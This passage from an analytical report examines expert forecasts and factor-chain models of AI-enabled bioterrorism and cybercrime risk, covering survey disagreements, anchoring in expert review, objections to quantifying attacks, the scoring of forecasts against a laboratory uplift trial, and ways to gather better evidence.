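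The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports how protective measures changed the surveyed experts' estimates. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies stopped users from getting around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

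Medians like these hide very large disagreements. FRI later surveyed 77 people about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median was again 0.3 percent. But a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

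Righetti also had 11 people review his model in March and April 2025. He chose six experts, partly because their published work expressed different views, and FRI recommended five superforecasters. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on it. They gave a range for every factor, saw the overall estimate the model calculated from their answers, and could then give a different one.

For some factors, the ranges of different reviewers did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain. The group's combined range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, about 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. For the six experts alone, expected deaths ranged from 58 to 237,000 a year.

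Yet the reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's. Their median was 0.1 percent a year for the baseline chance of an epidemic, compared with his 0.15 percent, and 0.6 percent for the chance with more capable AI, compared with his 1 percent.

The experts' median estimates are not always consistent with each other. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. In this scenario AI does not make an epidemic deadlier, so expected deaths should have tripled too. Each expert may still have been consistent, because different experts can be in the middle on different questions.

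### Reviewers who had read the draft

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weak evidence that he is right, because they read a draft of his report before giving their final estimates. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Righetti acknowledges the problem but thought the reviewers would benefit from seeing the evidence.

Seeing Righetti's draft may have strongly influenced the reviewers' estimates of the rate of attempts. Respondents to the first FRI survey, who had not seen his estimates, typically gave about 10 attempts per million people with doctorates, over 30 times his figure of 0.3. The reviewers were much closer to him. He describes the superforecasters' rates as somewhat higher than his own, for example three times as high for science and engineering graduates. All five of these superforecasters had also taken part in the FRI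 survey.

The draft may have corrected the reviewers' misunderstanding of the question, persuaded them with good arguments, or anchored them to its numbers. Righetti could have tested for anchoring by giving half the reviewers a draft with different numbers. If the draft already contained his error in the rate of assassination plots, the reviewers may have relied on that error too.

FRI's estimate of 0.3 percent avoids this problem, and Righetti points out that his 0.15 percent is close to it. But FRI's survey covered all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states. If lone attackers and very small groups account for half of that risk, the comparable estimate is 0.15 percent, the same as Righetti's, but if they account for a tenth, it is only 0.03 percent. Righetti also co-wrote the survey and used its answers as evidence for several factors, though he says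 he did not know its median for the overall risk when he made his own estimate.

The review still has some value. Experts with different views had several hours to look for mistakes and could have rejected the model's result, but as a group they found it reasonable.

### Objections to quantifying terrorism

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security. The department had used experts' probability estimates for a long series of events, including the terrorists' decisions. The committee thought the model was too complicated and that it was a mistake to treat an intelligent enemy's decisions as random. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these problems.

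Righetti's model avoids some of the complexity, since it has only six factors and anyone can change them in an online version. He also interviewed experts and explains their arguments alongside the numbers. But his model still treats the decision to attempt an attack as a fixed probability. In the AI scenario, he doubles that probability for most people, which only roughly accounts for how attackers respond to their chances of success.

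Brown and Cox (2011) made a related objection. Even if experts' probabilities are well calibrated, attackers may know things that the experts do not, and they can investigate their options before choosing one. Suppose that an attacker has ten possible targets, and experts correctly judge that each has a 10 percent chance of being vulnerable. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the attacker can find out which targets are vulnerable, and they are independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one is

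**1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%**

Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting an attempt only once a criminal group has found a vulnerable system. Their model handles changes over time less well. They cite the ransomware group Clop, which used to steal data and encrypt its victims' systems but now increasingly only steals data. Their ransomware scenario requires both, so if half of the groups in it made the same change, the model would show harm falling by half, even if the criminals earned as much as before.

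Adaptation is a more serious problem for the cyber chain because criminals make hundreds of attempts and can learn from each one. A lone biological attacker might complete only one attempt and would have much less chance to learn. However, modellers can see changes in criminals' methods in the records and update the cyber chain every year.

That attacker could still switch to another weapon if better screening made a virus harder to produce. Total deaths from terrorism would then fall by less than the epidemic model implied. However, a bomb or a poison would normally kill far fewer people than an epidemic, so most of the benefit would remain.

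The objection that the numbers are falsely precise applies more strongly to biology. A figure of 0.15 percent looks like a measurement, but Righetti's own range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Even the ranges can be misleading. Righetti combined the reviewers' answers by taking the median of their lower ends and the median of their upper ends. If three people gave ranges of 0.001 to 0.01 percent, 0.05 to 0.5 percent, and 1 to 10 percent, this method would produce 0.05 to 0.5 percent. That is the second person's range, and it excludes every value in the other two.

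Murray and colleagues instead use one randomly chosen expert's answers in each run of their simulation, so unusual opinions still affect the result. This method would also keep more of the disagreement in the biological estimates.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that words are even less precise. Two people could both call an attack "very unlikely" when one means a chance of one in a hundred and the other one in ten thousand, and not realise that they disagree. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

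A very uncertain estimate can also be enough for some decisions. At the bottom of Righetti's range, the chance of an epidemic is 0.02 percent a year. Since an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. A measure that halved the risk would save an average of 250 lives a year, worth about $2.2 billion at the value per life he uses. If it cost less than that each year, it would be worthwhile anywhere in his range. Brown and Cox similarly recommend choosing measures that work well under many different assumptions about attackers.

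### Scoring forecasts

For a common cybercrime, a year of good records could show that a forecast was wrong. The ransomware chain implies 128 successful attacks a year, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the attacks are independent. If AI doubled the number to 256, chance alone could not plausibly explain the difference.

Showing that AI caused the increase would be much harder, because police operations, new software flaws and changes in reporting also affect the count. Defenders will also start to use AI, which Murray and colleagues' models leave out.

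Published scores for the accuracy of experts' estimates of the factors in a cyberattack are hard to find. The closest example is GovAI's survey about computer worms, in which the forecasts of AI's hacking ability looked too cautious within months. In the same survey, experts gave a 12 percent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance. Because both groups thought such a worm was unlikely, not seeing one by the end of the year would be little evidence of which group was right.

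Biology has a clearer example. Before the results of the 2026 laboratory trial were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the trial's three central tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
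| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that one trial is not enough to establish whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a good prediction. A factor chain often needs the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply 2. The trial's main result was 0.79, and its later statistical analysis estimated 1.32 for the same three tasks. The virologists did better by this measure, although they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

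Skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting an epidemic. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the XPT, an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophic biological risks than biorisk experts did. If skill at short-term forecasting carried over, it would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But in FRI's later survey, the 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, not very different from the 0.3 percent for everyone.

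After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasts also became more alike, but respondents had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

Most participants in FRI's first survey also predicted that AI would not match the top team of virologists on the laboratory problem test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

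This also tests earlier forecasts of how such a result would affect risk. The median expert had said that the yearly risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI reached this level. When FRI ran its second survey, after o3 had reached it, the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. The respondents were not all the same, and some may have expected safeguards to keep the risk down. Even so, experts who predict a fivefold increase in risk from a hypothetical test result may not raise their forecasts that much once the result is real. Both factor chains depend on predictions of this kind.

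### What 50 quiet years can show

There is no comparable way to score the forecast of an epidemic attack. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of going 50 years without one is

**(1 − 0.0015)^50 ≈ 93%**

for Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent, and

**(1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 61%**

for a risk of 1 percent. Fifty quiet years are thus only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk. Someone who first thought the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 60 to 40. To favour it by 20 to 1 would take about 350 years without an attack.

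| Yearly risk | Chance of 50 years without an epidemic attack |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | 99.8% |
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 6% | 5% |

The record makes a risk of 6 percent a year or more hard to believe. But it is little help in judging whether the risk is 1 percent or 200 times lower, and the upper and lower quarters of FRI's forecasters were that far apart. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information.

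The past 50 years also provide no direct evidence about the 1 percent figure in Righetti's AI scenario, because attackers did not have such AI systems. After such systems become available, the probability of ten years without an attack would be 98.5 percent at the baseline risk and 90 percent at the 1 percent risk. By the end of those ten years, the AI systems would probably have changed again.

### Better evidence for the biological factors

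Larger laboratory trials would improve the estimates of laboratory success, especially if they included people with science degrees and doctorates. FRI asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

Righetti's chain gives a similar increase. If AI made laboratory success five times as likely for everyone without a doctorate and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be

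**(0.0059 + 5 × 0.0016 + 5 × 0.0003) × 20% ≈ 0.31%**

or about twice the baseline. The forecasters and the chain thus agree fairly well on how much such a trial should matter, though both could be wrong about the baseline.

Tests of screening could provide evidence about operational success. Authorised testers can place orders that should raise an alarm and count how many the companies stop. If companies stopped 80 of 100 orders, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 71 to 87 percent. This average could overstate the protection if attackers looked for the company with the weakest checks. An industry association called an earlier test misleading, so testers and companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

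Classified records could help most in estimating the rate of attempts, where the top of Righetti's range for people with doctorates is 100 times the bottom. If a complete count found the roughly 80 attempts that his rates imply for 1993 to 2024, its 95 percent range would be only about 63 to 100. Security agencies could publish such a count, perhaps broken down by the attackers' education, without describing any cases.

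No agency's list will be complete, but comparing two lists can help estimate what is missing. Suppose that one agency knows of 20 attempts, another knows of 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second agency then knows of half of the first agency's cases. If it finds the same share of all attempts, the total is

**20 × 15 / 10 = 30**

Together the two agencies know of 25 attempts, so about five are missing from both lists. This estimate assumes that the agencies find cases independently. If they share information, more cases will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if some people work so quietly that neither agency could have found them.
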